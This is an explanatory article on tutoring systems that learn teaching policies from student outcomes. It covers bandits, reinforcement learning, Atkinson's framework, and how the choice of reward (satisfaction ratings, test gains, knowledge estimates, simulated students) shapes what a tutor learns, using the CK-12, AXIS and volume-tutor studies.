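# Tutoring systems trained on how much students learn

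## How a tutoring system can learn from its students' results

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that sets a student problems and helps with them one step at a time. Researchers have built such systems since the late 1960s, for subjects ranging from school algebra to aircraft electronics repair. In most of them, a teacher or programmer wrote the teaching rules, such as showing a hint after two mistakes in a row. Some systems derive part of those rules from data. They try different hints, explanations or exercises on different students, record how each student does afterwards, and make more use of those that were followed by better results.

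An algorithm of this sort learns to raise a number its designers choose, called the *reward*. The reward might be a satisfaction rating, the share of right answers during practice, or the score on a test a month later. A tutor that does well on one of these can do badly on another, so a good deal of the research is about which one to use.

### The two loops

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes tutoring systems as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task and picks the next one. A task might be a full physics problem, and takes anywhere from a few minutes to an hour. The inner loop runs once per step, which is one entry the student makes on the way to a solution, such as a line of algebra. This loop marks the step, offers hints, and updates the *student model*, the stored record of what the student seems to have mastered.

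The simplest common outer loop shows a menu and lets the student choose. Others follow a fixed sequence, or keep assigning problems from one unit until the student has mastered it. The most elaborate compares the skills each problem needs with the student model, and might look for a problem that uses many skills the student already has and two new ones. Inner loops differ a lot in when they give help. Andes, a physics tutor, immediately colours each step green or red but gives a hint only if the student clicks a button. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn described as the most widely used system of its day, also gives help unasked after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer.

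Each of these is a *policy*, a rule that determines what the system does next based on its information about the student. "Hint after two wrong steps" is a simple policy. In a learned policy, an algorithm sets the rule using students' results.

The science courses of the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit, use both loops. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses these courses. The outer loop picks a question near the student's estimated ability. If the first answer is wrong, the inner loop chooses one *assistance action*, which can be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of the key words, the first letter of the answer, or no help at all. The student then tries again. The system updates its ability estimate from the first answer, and the outer loop picks another question, until the student has ten right.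 Human experts wrote all the hints, and the algorithm only chooses among them.

### One student, start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tutor that teaches children aged roughly 9 to 12 about volume. It is a good example because its designers tested children before and after they used it. The child works on a problem set in a fantasy story, with a monster the child has picked acting as guide in a chat panel.

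An imaginary fourth-grader gets three questions right on an eight-question pre-test and fills in a short survey on maths anxiety. She then begins a six-step volume problem. On the second step she enters a wrong answer and types that she is stuck. The software represents her situation as eight numbers: her grade, her pre-test score, her anxiety score, the step she is on, her failed attempts at it, and three scores computed from her message, for positive tone, negative tone and how much it resembles a request for help. A small neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for each of four replies: a direct hint, general encouragement, a leading question about unit cubes, or a smiley. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In this example it draws the hint, and she tries again and gets the step right.

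After the last step she takes the post-test, which has the same eight questions with different numbers in them. Now the system can work out the reward:

R = Σ max(0, post − pre) − 0.013 × (hints) + 0.1 × (replies marked helpful) − 8 × (1 if the child quit)

The sum runs over the eight questions. Suppose a student got three questions right that she had missed before, missed one she had previously gotten right, saw ten hints, and clicked "helpful" once. Her reward is 3 − 0.13 + 0.1 = 2.97. The question she newly missed doesn't lower her reward, because the formula counts only rises. Quitting would have lowered it by as much as the largest possible gain on the test.

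After every five children, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices that came before high rewards become more likely. A child's results therefore change the tutor slightly for later children, but not for her.

The overall result was weak. The average score of the 258 children with the guide rose from 4.87 to 5.72 out of 8, while that of 68 children in a comparison group rose from 5.46 to 5.89. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant. Ruan and colleagues did find the largest benefit among the children with the lowest pre-test scores. But the comparison group had neither the story nor the guide, so even for them it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the learned policy and how much from the presence of a friendly monster as a guide.

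### Bandits, and the price of finding out

The simplest algorithm for learning such choices is the *multi-armed bandit*, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In a tutor, each question has its own row of machines, one per available hint. Every hint has some average effect on the reward, nobody knows the averages in advance, and the algorithm has to find the best one by trial. In symbols, the best action *a*\* for a question is the one with the highest expected reward:

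a\* = argmax E[r | a]

A *contextual bandit* also uses facts about the student, *x*, and picks the action with the highest E[r | a, x]. It might show key-word definitions to students who have been answering slowly and a worked hint to everyone else. Schmucker and colleagues point out that this can beat the plain bandit only if the best action varies between students.

Both kinds face a trade-off between *exploration*, trying actions whose effect is still uncertain, and *exploitation*, using the best action found so far. Suppose hint A has helped six students out of ten and hint B five out of ten. Trying both hints means some students keep getting the worse one, but switching to A for good ends the data collection on B, which might prove better over a thousand students. CK-12 explored first and exploited later. From August 2022 to January 2023, its biology course chose among the available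 assistance actions at random, with equal chances. The researchers then trained a policy on the records and put it into use.

What a bandit leaves out is sequence. It treats each choice as complete in itself, whereas an explanation on Monday may decide which exercise is any use on Tuesday. *Reinforcement learning*, in the fuller sense of the term, means learning a policy for a series of decisions that affect one another. (Some writers count bandits as its simplest case.)

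### Atkinson's four ingredients

In *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (1972), the psychologist Richard Atkinson listed four things needed to derive the best teaching policy: a model of the learning process, a list of allowed instructional actions, an objective, and a scale that assigns costs to the actions and payoffs to reaching the objective.

They closely match the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard mathematical form for sequential choice problems. An MDP has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

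| Atkinson's ingredient | Part of an MDP | In the volume tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the learning process | States and transition probabilities | Eight numbers describe the child; the algorithm learns from outcomes without an explicit transition model |
| Allowed actions | Actions | Hint, encouragement, leading question, smiley |
| Objective | What the reward measures | A better post-test, and no quitting |
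| Scale of costs and payoffs | Size of the reward | 1 point per question gained, 0.013 off per hint, 8 off for quitting |

The volume tutor has no entry in the first row, which is common in recent work. With data from enough students, an algorithm can learn a teaching policy directly, without a theory of how students learn. Researchers of Atkinson's generation could not do this, so they worked from explicit models.

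Groen and Atkinson (1966), in *Models for Optimizing the Learning Process*, give a small example. A student has two words to learn and time for three rounds of practice, each on one word. At the start the chance of an error is 0.6 on the first word and 0.9 on the second, and each round halves the chance of an error on the word practised. The state is the pair of error chances, the action is the choice of word, and the reward is the expected score on a two-word test at the end. Practising the harder word all three times gives an expected score of 1.29. Practising the harder word twice and the easier word once gives 1.48, the highest expected score possible.

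They found the answer by *dynamic programming*, a method that begins at the last decision and works backwards. If *w* is the current state, *d* a decision and *T(w, d)* the state it leads to, then the best result with *n* stages left is

fₙ(w) = max over d of fₙ₋₁(T(w, d))

The alternative is to list every possible course of the lesson. With two words and two possible responses, that list passes a million entries by the tenth stage. In the two-word example, all three ways of ordering that 2–1 split work equally well, because practising one word has no effect on the other and the student never forgets. If the model includes forgetting, order matters and the problem becomes much harder.

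The example also assumes that the tutor knows the student's state, but a real tutor sees only answers. Suppose there is an even chance that a student knows a word, and the question has four options. A student who knows the word always answers correctly, and one who doesn't guesses right a quarter of the time. After a right answer, the chance that the student knows the word rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. After a wrong answer, it drops to zero. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the state is hidden and the policy has to work from probabilities about it. For example, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a POMDP to students' progress and used it to pick each student's next practice problem. A large language model (LLM) supplied much of the evidence by reading the code the students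 submitted.

Atkinson also showed how much hangs on the third ingredient, the objective. Imagine a school with a fixed amount of time on a computer reading program to share among its first-graders. For child *i*, the predicted reading score at the end of the year after time *t* on the program is

Pᵢ(t) = αᵢ − βᵢ e^(−γᵢt)

where αᵢ is the highest level the child could reach, αᵢ − βᵢ the lowest, and γᵢ the rate of progress. Atkinson worked out the best allocation for one class under several objectives. Maximising the class average put the predicted mean 15% above that of an equal split, but it also raised the variance by roughly 15%, since it let the fast learners run ahead. A second objective was to maximise the average on condition that the variance grew no larger than it would have been without the program. That gave up about half of the gain (8% instead of 15%) and reduced the variance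 by 6%. These were calculations and no school had yet tried them. Still, the same model of learning, the same children and the same hours produced quite different teaching, purely because someone wrote down a different goal.

Atkinson thought the learning models of the day were "totally inadequate" as accounts of how people store and retrieve information, though simple ones could still yield useful strategies. He called costs and returns straightforward in the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term", a concern that still holds.

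### From teaching machines to language models

In 1960 Ronald Howard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published one of the founding texts on Markov decision processes. The same year he wrote a two-page article suggesting that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. His student Richard Smallwood took up the idea in a doctoral dissertation, *A Decision Structure for Teaching Machines*, which the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Richard D. Smallwood* page dates to 1962. Groen and Atkinson credit Smallwood with the first use of dynamic programming to design instruction. Howard's general method requires observable states, which most models of learning lack. A 1964 attempt to extend the method led to equations that could not be solved in any nontrivial case. Smallwood's teaching problem later led to Edward Sondik's 1971 dissertation on planning in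 partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which is now a large branch of AI and control theory.

Early experiments with students had mixed results. In 1965 Atkinson and three colleagues compared a theoretically optimal order of practice with a random one. Students tended to learn faster during practice with the optimal order, but their post-test scores did not differ significantly. Groen and Atkinson concluded that the underlying model was too simple, and suspected that it needed to account for forgetting or short-term memory. Atkinson's later vocabulary model did include forgetting, and in his 1972 experiment students taught with it remembered roughly twice as much a week later as students who practiced in random order. Howard's circle went back to other problems, Atkinson left research for the National Science Foundation in 1975, and few people derived teaching policies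 this way again until the early 2000s.

By then intelligent tutoring systems were producing detailed logs and reinforcement learning had become a field of its own. Around 2010 Min Chi and colleagues modelled a physics tutor as an MDP with just 16 states. Deep reinforcement learning later replaced such tables of states with neural networks, often small ones. The volume tutor's network, for example, has two layers of 16 units. The newest tutors are language models that write their own explanations instead of choosing from prepared hints, so their set of possible actions is open-ended. Adak, Hazra and colleagues coded 88 studies of these tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026). Fifteen trained or optimised a tutoring policy, ten measured learning in human students, and one tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Many of the 88 were not meant to measure learning,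 so the low counts don't show that those studies failed. But they do mean there is little evidence about whether the newest tutors have lasting effects.

### Three rewards that all go by the name of learning

Researchers describe many of these systems as optimised for learning, and the phrase covers three different practices.

The most literal reward is **a real test score**. Students take a test before and after the tutor teaches them, and the algorithm tries to increase the difference between their scores. *HOPE* (2023), a method for judging teaching policies from past data, used records of students who read a textbook, took a 14-problem pre-test, worked with the tutor and then took a 20-problem post-test. The only reward was the *normalised learning gain* at the end, which in its usual form divides a student's rise by the largest rise that was possible, so going from 50% to 75% counts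 as 0.5. The volume tutor also uses test scores, with small additions to the reward for hints, clicks and quitting. Such scores come from real people working without help, but they are available only after the teaching ends and are slow to collect. The *HOPE* records took seven semesters to gather. The scores also reflect only what the test covers, and 14 of the 20 post-test problems had the same structure as the pre-test problems.

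Other systems base the reward on **a model's estimate of the student's knowledge**. CK-12's main formula gives a weight of 0.4 to whether the student gets the question right on the second attempt and 0.6 to an ability estimate. The estimate comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that infer ability from answers while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. CK-12's estimate uses the student's real answers, but some language-model tutors are trained on predicted ones. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a method in which a knowledge-tracing model, which estimates a student's mastery from earlier answers, predicts whether the student would answer correctly after each candidate reply from the tutor. Training then favours replies based on these predictions and a score for teaching style. An estimate is available immediately, so it can guide every decision the tutor makes.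 However, the tutor may learn to raise the estimate without improving the student's knowledge. For example, if the model treats lucky guesses as mastery, training will reward the tutor for producing them.

The last practice is to reward **a simulated student's score**, with no human learner in the training. One language model tutors another, which plays the student, and the reward depends on how often the simulated student solves the problem after the conversation. Developers do this mostly for practical reasons. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with real students is difficult at large scale, so developers ask experts to play students or prompt a language model to do it. A model in that role is a poor guide to how people learn, and it has trouble following even the power law of practice, the pattern in which people improve quickly at first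 and then more and more slowly. *StudentSim* adds that the model judging the simulated student is typically the same general-purpose model that plays it, so the reward can be no better than that model's ability to stay in the student's role.

The reward used to train a tutor is separate from the evidence used to judge it. Chung and colleagues chose exercises by planning inside a fitted model of the student, but they tested the tutor in a randomised trial with real students. Adak and colleagues report that in the trial, which ran for five months in high schools, students whose exercises the algorithm chose did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence.

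## What to reward: satisfaction, correct answers or test gains

Nobody can observe learning directly, so a designer has to reward something observable instead. The easiest option is to ask students whether the help was good, as at least two systems did in the 2010s. Many later systems reward performance, partly because students can misjudge how much they have learned.

### Bandits that ask the student

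*AXIS* (Williams, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that gets its explanations from students. After solving a maths problem and seeing the answer, a student may read an earlier student's explanation, rate its helpfulness from 1 to 10, and write her own. A filter removes new explanations that are very short, or whose writers rate their own knowledge or the explanation low. A bandit algorithm then chooses which of the remaining explanations to show, using the helpfulness ratings as its reward.

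The bandit gives each new explanation an optimistic starting estimate, as if two students had already rated it 9 and 10, for an expected rating of 9.5. Two real ratings of 5 lower this to 7.25, the average of all four. The bandit then uses Thompson sampling, which shows each explanation with a probability equal to its chance of being the best in the pool. New explanations therefore get a trial, and the bandit soon shows bad ones less often.

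AXIS collected 60 to 72 explanations for each of four problems from 150 paid online participants, and the filter let through between 9 and 12 per problem. The researchers then ran an experiment with 524 new people, who solved the same problems and saw the right answers. Some also saw an explanation from AXIS's pool, its rejects or an instructional designer. Everyone then took a 12-problem test without feedback. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points with explanations from AXIS and by 2.7 points with answers alone. It rose by only 2 points with the rejected explanations, so reading just any explanation wasn't enough. The researchers found no significant difference between AXIS's explanations and the designer's.

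A system that rewarded ratings ended up with explanations that teach. But the rejected explanations had failed the filter, and no student had rated them before the experiment. So the comparison tests the filter and the bandit together and can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Williams, Rafferty and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Online Problems Through Instructor-Centered Tools for Randomized Experiments*, put the same kind of bandit into three Harvard courses. Their system, DynamicProblem, asks students to rate messages from 0 to 10. In a probability course with 68 students, the bandit could show the bare answer, a hint or a full worked solution. Students rated the full solution highest and the bare answer lowest, so the bandit became more likely to show the full solution to later students. The researchers did not measure whether students learned more from it. In a public policy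 course with 102 students, students rated an analogy between the power of a statistical test and that of a telescope slightly higher than a technical explanation, which surprised the instructor.

Only the third instructor, who taught calculus to 36 students, also measured learning, using accuracy on four later problems. With two messages to compare and so few students, only a very large effect would have been noticeable. The researchers acknowledge that DynamicProblem collects opinions and doesn't measure learning. They cite AXIS as evidence that helpfulness ratings predict learning, but this evidence is weak because the AXIS experiment didn't isolate the ratings.

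### When students misjudge their own learning

A worked solution is easy to follow, and people tend to mistake ease for learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues tested this in introductory physics courses at Harvard (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019). In the twelfth week of term, they randomly divided the students into two groups with different instructors. For a class on static equilibrium, one group had a polished lecture in which the instructor solved example problems while students copied the answers onto a handout. The other group used the same handout but tried each problem in small teams before the instructor showed them the same solution. For the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods.

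After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". Then they took a 12-question test, written by a colleague who had not seen the teaching materials. The experiment ran over two semesters with 149 students in all. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile of the lecture group, but they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A bandit algorithm choosing between the two classes would therefore settle on the lecture if it were rewarded for survey ratings and the active class if it were rewarded for test scores.

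Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who rated the instructor as effective, by which they mostly meant clear, organised and smooth, also felt they had learned more. Students with a stronger background in physics had a sense of how much they had learned that matched their scores somewhat better.

In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a later randomised trial with a similar design, medical students instead felt they had learned more in the active session. They already had university degrees and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that advanced students may be better at evaluating their own learning. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a gap more like the Harvard one. In that survey, 77% of students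 in classes with little group activity agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. Since the gap can change direction from one group to another, a designer can't correct ratings by subtracting a constant.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings still have advantages. They arrive within seconds and are almost free to collect. A rating on a ten-point scale also carries finer information than a right or wrong answer, and it concerns the explanation itself, whereas success on the next problem depends on many other things. Williams and colleagues chose ratings for AXIS for these reasons. These advantages matter most in small classes, where a bandit has few results to go on. They matter less with more students, because random noise in test results averages out as the data grow. A consistent preference for smooth explanations doesn't average out, so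 more ratings may only make the bandit favor the wrong explanation more strongly.

Satisfaction also affects whether students keep using a tutor and whether instructors keep using a teaching method. Deslauriers and colleagues note that a third of instructors who try active teaching return to lecturing, many citing student complaints. But software can record directly when students quit, and Ruan and colleagues include quitting in the volume tutor's reward along with student opinion. In that reward, ten "helpful" clicks count as much as one more correct test answer, so opinion can matter a good deal even though the reward is based mainly on test scores.

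### Raw and normalised gains

The simplest measure of learning from tests is the *raw gain*, the post-test score minus the pre-test score. A student who goes from 20% to 60% has a raw gain of 0.4. One who goes from 80% to 90% has a raw gain of 0.1, but could have gained at most 0.2. The normalised learning gain allows for this by dividing by the room for improvement. With scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

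g = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Both students now get 0.5, since 0.4/0.8 and 0.1/0.2 are equal.

The physicist Richard Hake brought this formula into wide use in 1998 to compare whole classes. His example in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* is a class whose average rises from 44% to 63%, which is 19 points out of a possible 56, or 0.34. Hake found that 48 courses with interactive teaching had an average normalised gain about two standard deviations above that of 14 traditional courses. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) uses a probability model of learning to try to explain why the measure works across classes with very different starting scores. In a very simple model of this kind, a course gives a student the same chance *g* of learning each thing she doesn't yet know, and she forgets nothing. Her expected post-test score is then pre + g(1 − pre),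 so Hake's formula recovers *g* whatever her starting score.

The formula works poorly for individual students near the top of the scale. A student who slips from 90% to 80% gets −0.1/0.1 = −1, while one who slips from 20% to 10% gets only −0.125. On a ten-question test, one careless mistake can cause the drop from 90% to 80%, and it cancels out the gains of two students who each learned half of what they were missing. The best possible value is 1, there is no fixed lower limit, and after a perfect pre-test the formula divides by zero. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) gives these problems as the reason researchers so often compute the gain from class averages. Class averages are little help to a training algorithm, which usually needs a reward for each student.

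In 2007, Marx and Cummings proposed a correction called *normalised change*. It keeps the formula for students who improve but divides losses by the pre-test score, so values run from −1 to 1. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, describes the method, which also leaves out students who score 0 or 100% on both tests. The drop from 90% to 80% now scores −0.11, but a drop from 20% to 10% scores −0.5, so the heavy penalty for a single mistake now falls on the weakest students.

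Researchers also disagree about whether normalising achieves its purpose of making students with different starting scores comparable. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016), Nissen, Talbot and colleagues used the scores of 4,551 students in 89 courses to compare normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the rise in scores by their spread. They concluded that normalised gain favours groups with high pre-test scores. Marx and Cummings had found the opposite bias. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) cites a third view, that the apparent bias may arise only because researchers leave out other predictors of gain, such as scientific reasoning skill.

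The choice between raw and normalised gain can change what a tutor learns to do. Suppose a course has a ten-question test, and half the students start with two questions right and half with eight. Hint A gets the beginners three more questions and does nothing for the advanced students. Hint B gets the advanced students one more question and does nothing for the beginners. Hint A has the higher average raw gain (0.15 against 0.05), but Hint B has the higher average normalised gain (0.25 against 0.19). A plain bandit has to choose one hint for everyone, so it would choose A if rewarded for raw gain and B if rewarded for normalised gain. A contextual bandit that knows the pre-test scores can give each group its own hint, and it would choose the same hints under either formula, because dividing by a student's room for improvement doesn't change which hint is best for her.

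### Ceilings, luck and unreliable tests

A test can't measure improvement in a student who already has full marks. Some children in the volume study scored 8 out of 8 on one of the two tests. Ruan and colleagues note that this *ceiling effect* may have hidden more progress in the comparison group, which started slightly higher. Normalising doesn't remove the ceiling, and it can misrepresent how much children learned. A normalised gain of 75% among children who began with six or more questions right means at most 1.5 more questions, while a gain of 30% among those who began with two or fewer means at least 1.8 more.

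Low scorers' gains are hard to interpret for a different reason, *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose every child in a class has an even chance of getting each of eight questions right. A few will be unlucky and get two or fewer. On the next test they will average four, even if they have learned nothing. In the volume study's main experiment, children who began with two or fewer right gained 2.02 questions on average with the guide. Some of that gain is probably regression to the mean. The fair test is to compare them with similar children who had no guide, and that difference was not statistically significant.

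The volume tutor's reward adds to this problem by counting only rises. A child with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has a 25% chance of going from wrong to right on each one. Over eight questions, the expected reward is 2 even if the child learns nothing. Every policy gets the same bonus, so it doesn't favour one kind of help over another, but it makes the tutor look more effective than it is.

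A gain also contains the errors of two tests. Psychometricians define a test's *reliability* as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students. If the pre-test and post-test have the same spread and the same reliability *r*, and the correlation between them is *c*, then

reliability of the gain = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If a pre-test and a post-test are both decent, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the correlation between them is 0.7, the gain scores have a reliability of only 0.33. Nissen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Furby, who advised researchers in a classic paper to frame questions about gains in some other way. Experimenters who assign students at random can do so by comparing the post-test scores of students who had the same pre-test score.

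This much noise also makes learning a policy slow. In the volume study, children with the guide improved by 0.4 of a question more than those without it. The children's results varied so widely that an experiment would need roughly 250 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. A tutor that has to compare several hints on each of thousands of questions needs far more students or a less noisy reward.

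### Estimating knowledge from answers

Post-tests come at the end, so many systems reward something that happens during practice. The simplest reward is a point for each right answer. *Optimizing Human Learning using Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this kind of short-term reward with a long-term one, such as an exam score, and raises the possibility of optimising several at once. But a right answer depends on how hard the question was as well as on what the student knows, so a tutor that picks its own questions could get more reward just by picking easy ones.

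Item response theory takes difficulty into account. In its simplest version, a student of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It is 88% if the question is two units easier and 12% if it is two units harder. A simple way to update the estimate of θ is to move it in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. A right answer to the easy question then raises the estimate by 0.12 of a step, and a right answer to the hard question raises it by 0.88. If the estimate is accurate, easy questions don't raise it on average, because the rare wrong answer lowers it by as much as all the right ones raise it. In the system that Schmucker and colleagues studied, only first attempts count towards the estimate, so help after a wrong first answer can raise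 it only by improving the answers to later questions.

Standard item response theory assumes that a student's ability stays constant while she answers, which makes sense in an exam but less so in a lesson. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, allows for learning along the way. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned and uses four probabilities: that the student knows the skill at the start, that she learns it during any one exercise, that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and that she makes a mistake despite knowing it.

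Set these at 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. After one right answer, the probability that she has the skill rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The student may also have learned the skill from the exercise itself, so the estimated probability that she knows it rises to 0.85. A second right answer raises it to 0.97. If her first answer had been wrong, the probability would have dropped to 0.29. Tutoring systems commonly move on to the next skill once the probability passes 0.95.

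### How the reward changes the teaching

That rule can lead to quite different teaching from a reward for learning, even though it sounds like one. Suppose the tutor has time for one more exercise, on either fractions or ratios. The student's probability of mastery is 0.94 for fractions and 0.30 for ratios, and the chances of learning, guessing and slipping are the same as before. The table gives the expected reward for each choice.

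| The reward is one point for | Exercise on fractions | Exercise on ratios |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| A skill that passes 95% | 0.86 | 0 |
| A skill the student newly learns | 0.01 | 0.14 |

A tutor rewarded for right answers, or for getting skills past 95%, will assign fractions because the student almost certainly knows them already. One more right answer would raise the estimated chance that the student knows fractions above 95%, while one on ratios would raise the estimate for that skill only to 73%. If the tutor is rewarded for real learning, it will assign ratios instead, because the student has far more left to learn there.

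But nobody can see whether a student has learned a skill. The 0.14 is the model's prediction, a 70% chance that she lacks the skill times a 20% chance that the exercise teaches it. If the model is wrong, perhaps because she is missing an earlier skill that ratios depend on, the tutor may keep assigning exercises that don't help her while the model still predicts a reward for them. The 95% rule at least requires her to get some answers right.

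A penalty on time can also change which exercise is best. Suppose a short exercise takes two minutes and raises the expected test score by 0.10, while a long one takes six minutes and raises it by 0.15. With no penalty, the long exercise is better. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, the short one is worth 0.06 and the long one 0.03. The short exercise becomes better once the penalty exceeds 0.0125 per minute, and above 0.05 the best policy is to teach nothing. Someone has to choose the penalty, and a very small one has little effect. With the volume tutor's penalty per hint, it would take about 77 hints to cancel out the reward for one more correct test answer.

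Bassen and colleagues applied the same idea to a large online course in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020). They trained a scheduler to produce high learning gains while assigning few activities. *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* describes the gain in that reward as the post-test score minus the pre-test score. It calls this normalised learning gain, though the name usually implies the division as well. In Bassen and colleagues' experiment with over 1,000 learners, the scheduler produced better gains than a fixed sequence, with fewer activities. Learners who chose their own activities gained about as much as those with the scheduler, but they did more activities and dropped out more often.

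## Bandits that choose hints and explanations

While a bandit is learning which hint has the highest expected reward for a question, it gives some students a worse one. Researchers call the total reward lost this way *regret*. If 60% of students answer correctly after hint A and 50% after hint B, a tutor that gives each hint to 500 students has a regret of 50 right answers.

Thompson sampling, which AXIS used with helpfulness ratings, keeps regret low by shifting towards the better hint as results come in. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (Rafferty, Ying and Williams, 2019) explains how it works when the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The algorithm stores two numbers for each hint, both starting at 1. It adds 1 to the first after every success and 1 to the second after every failure. The two numbers define a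 *beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. To choose a hint, the algorithm draws a random success rate from each hint's curve and shows the hint with the higher draw.

Suppose the first draws are 0.62 for A and 0.35 for B, so the algorithm shows A, and the student answers correctly. A's numbers become 2 and 1, which raises its expected success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, while B's stays at 1/2. The chance that the next student also gets A is now 2/3. If that student gets A and answers incorrectly, A's numbers become 2 and 2, and A and B are again equally likely to be shown. After six successes in ten tries for A and five in ten for B, the algorithm would show A about 67% of the time. With the same success rates over 100 tries each, it would show A about 92% of the time.

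### One million students and 43,355 actions

CK-12 collected its data by choosing help at random, first in biology and then, from January to May 2023, in chemistry, physics, life science, earth science and physical science. About one million students took part, and the system responded to a wrong answer more than 23.8 million times. It showed the help automatically, which makes the effect of the help easier to measure than in systems that wait for students to ask, because those who ask may differ from those who don't.

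Schmucker and colleagues then kept only each student's first practice session on a topic, dropped sessions with fewer than five questions, and left out cases where the student had asked for a hint before answering. They also required at least 100 records for every action. These filters left 10,210 questions with 43,355 actions. These are a minority of the questions in the courses, but they matter most because a few questions account for most of students' mistakes. In biology, 15.4% of the questions accounted for 80% of the wrong answers.

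The designers of the practice system wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged. To stand in for these aims, the researchers and subject experts settled on seven measures they could compute from the logs:

- whether the second attempt at the question was right
- the student's estimated ability at the end of the session
- whether the student reached the target of ten right answers
- the share of later questions answered correctly at the first attempt
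- whether the next question was right
- the average response time on later questions
- the student's own confidence rating at the end, on a three-point scale.

Which help is best often depends on which of these measures is used. Across the actions for a typical biology question, success on the second attempt had a correlation of 0.27 with final ability and only 0.04 with success on the next question. Confidence was barely correlated with the other measures. The researchers suggest this may be because the system gives harder questions to students who are doing well.

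On average the help did some good. Compared with asking students to try again without help, it raised second-attempt success in biology by 6.1 percentage points, final ability by 0.030 and the share of completed sessions by 0.6 points. But a substantial number of the actions did no better than no help at all, although experts had written them. The results for one question about proteins in cell membranes show the range:

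| Help shown | Second attempt right | Final ability | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| Hint on the prefix "mono-" | 69.3% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Hint on the word "integral" | 25.5% | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Definitions of key words | 25.9% | −0.23 | −0.03 |

The hint about "mono-" scores higher than the paragraph on the combined reward, which weights the second attempt at 0.4 and final ability at 0.6, even though the paragraph helped more students fix their answer. This may be because students can reuse the meaning of a prefix on other questions. But the ability estimates are so noisy that the hint's lead could easily be luck, even with over 900 records for each action.

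### How many students a hint needs

A standard formula gives the number of students needed to tell two actions apart. If δ is the difference between their average rewards and σ² is the variance of the reward among students who got the same action, each action needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last column applies the formula to the average variance and the average gap between the best and worst action that Schmucker and colleagues give for the 1,336 biology questions they evaluated.

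| Reward | Gap, δ | Variance, σ² | Students per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt right | 0.230 | 0.221 | about 66 |
| Final ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | about 620 |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 750 |

The gap in second-attempt success is large compared with the noise, because the student answers right after reading the help. But final ability depends on every question in the session, most of which have nothing to do with the hint.

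Even these numbers of students are probably too low. They are for telling the best action from the worst. The gap between the best action and a decent runner-up is smaller, and halving the gap quadruples the number of students needed. The measured gaps also contain noise. The biology data has about 420 records per action. If a question had six actions with the same effect on ability, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.24 between the highest and lowest averages, so much of the measured gap of 0.302 may not be real. For second attempts, chance would produce a gap of only about 0.06, compared with a measured gap of 0.230.

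Schmucker and colleagues ran into this problem in a first round of training. When they ranked actions by their effect on ability, the ranking often changed in records they had set aside for testing. They also tested each question for differences between the actions. Averaged over the six courses, second-attempt success differed significantly for 70.5% of questions, but ability differed significantly for only 11.0%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

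### A training objective for each question

The algorithm uses the data to choose which reward to train on for each question. It finds the action with the best combined reward and the action with the best second-attempt success. It then tests whether the first has a significantly higher combined reward than the second, using a one-sided Welch *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. If so, it trains on the combined reward. Otherwise it uses second-attempt success, which is less noisy and tends to rise along with the other measures.

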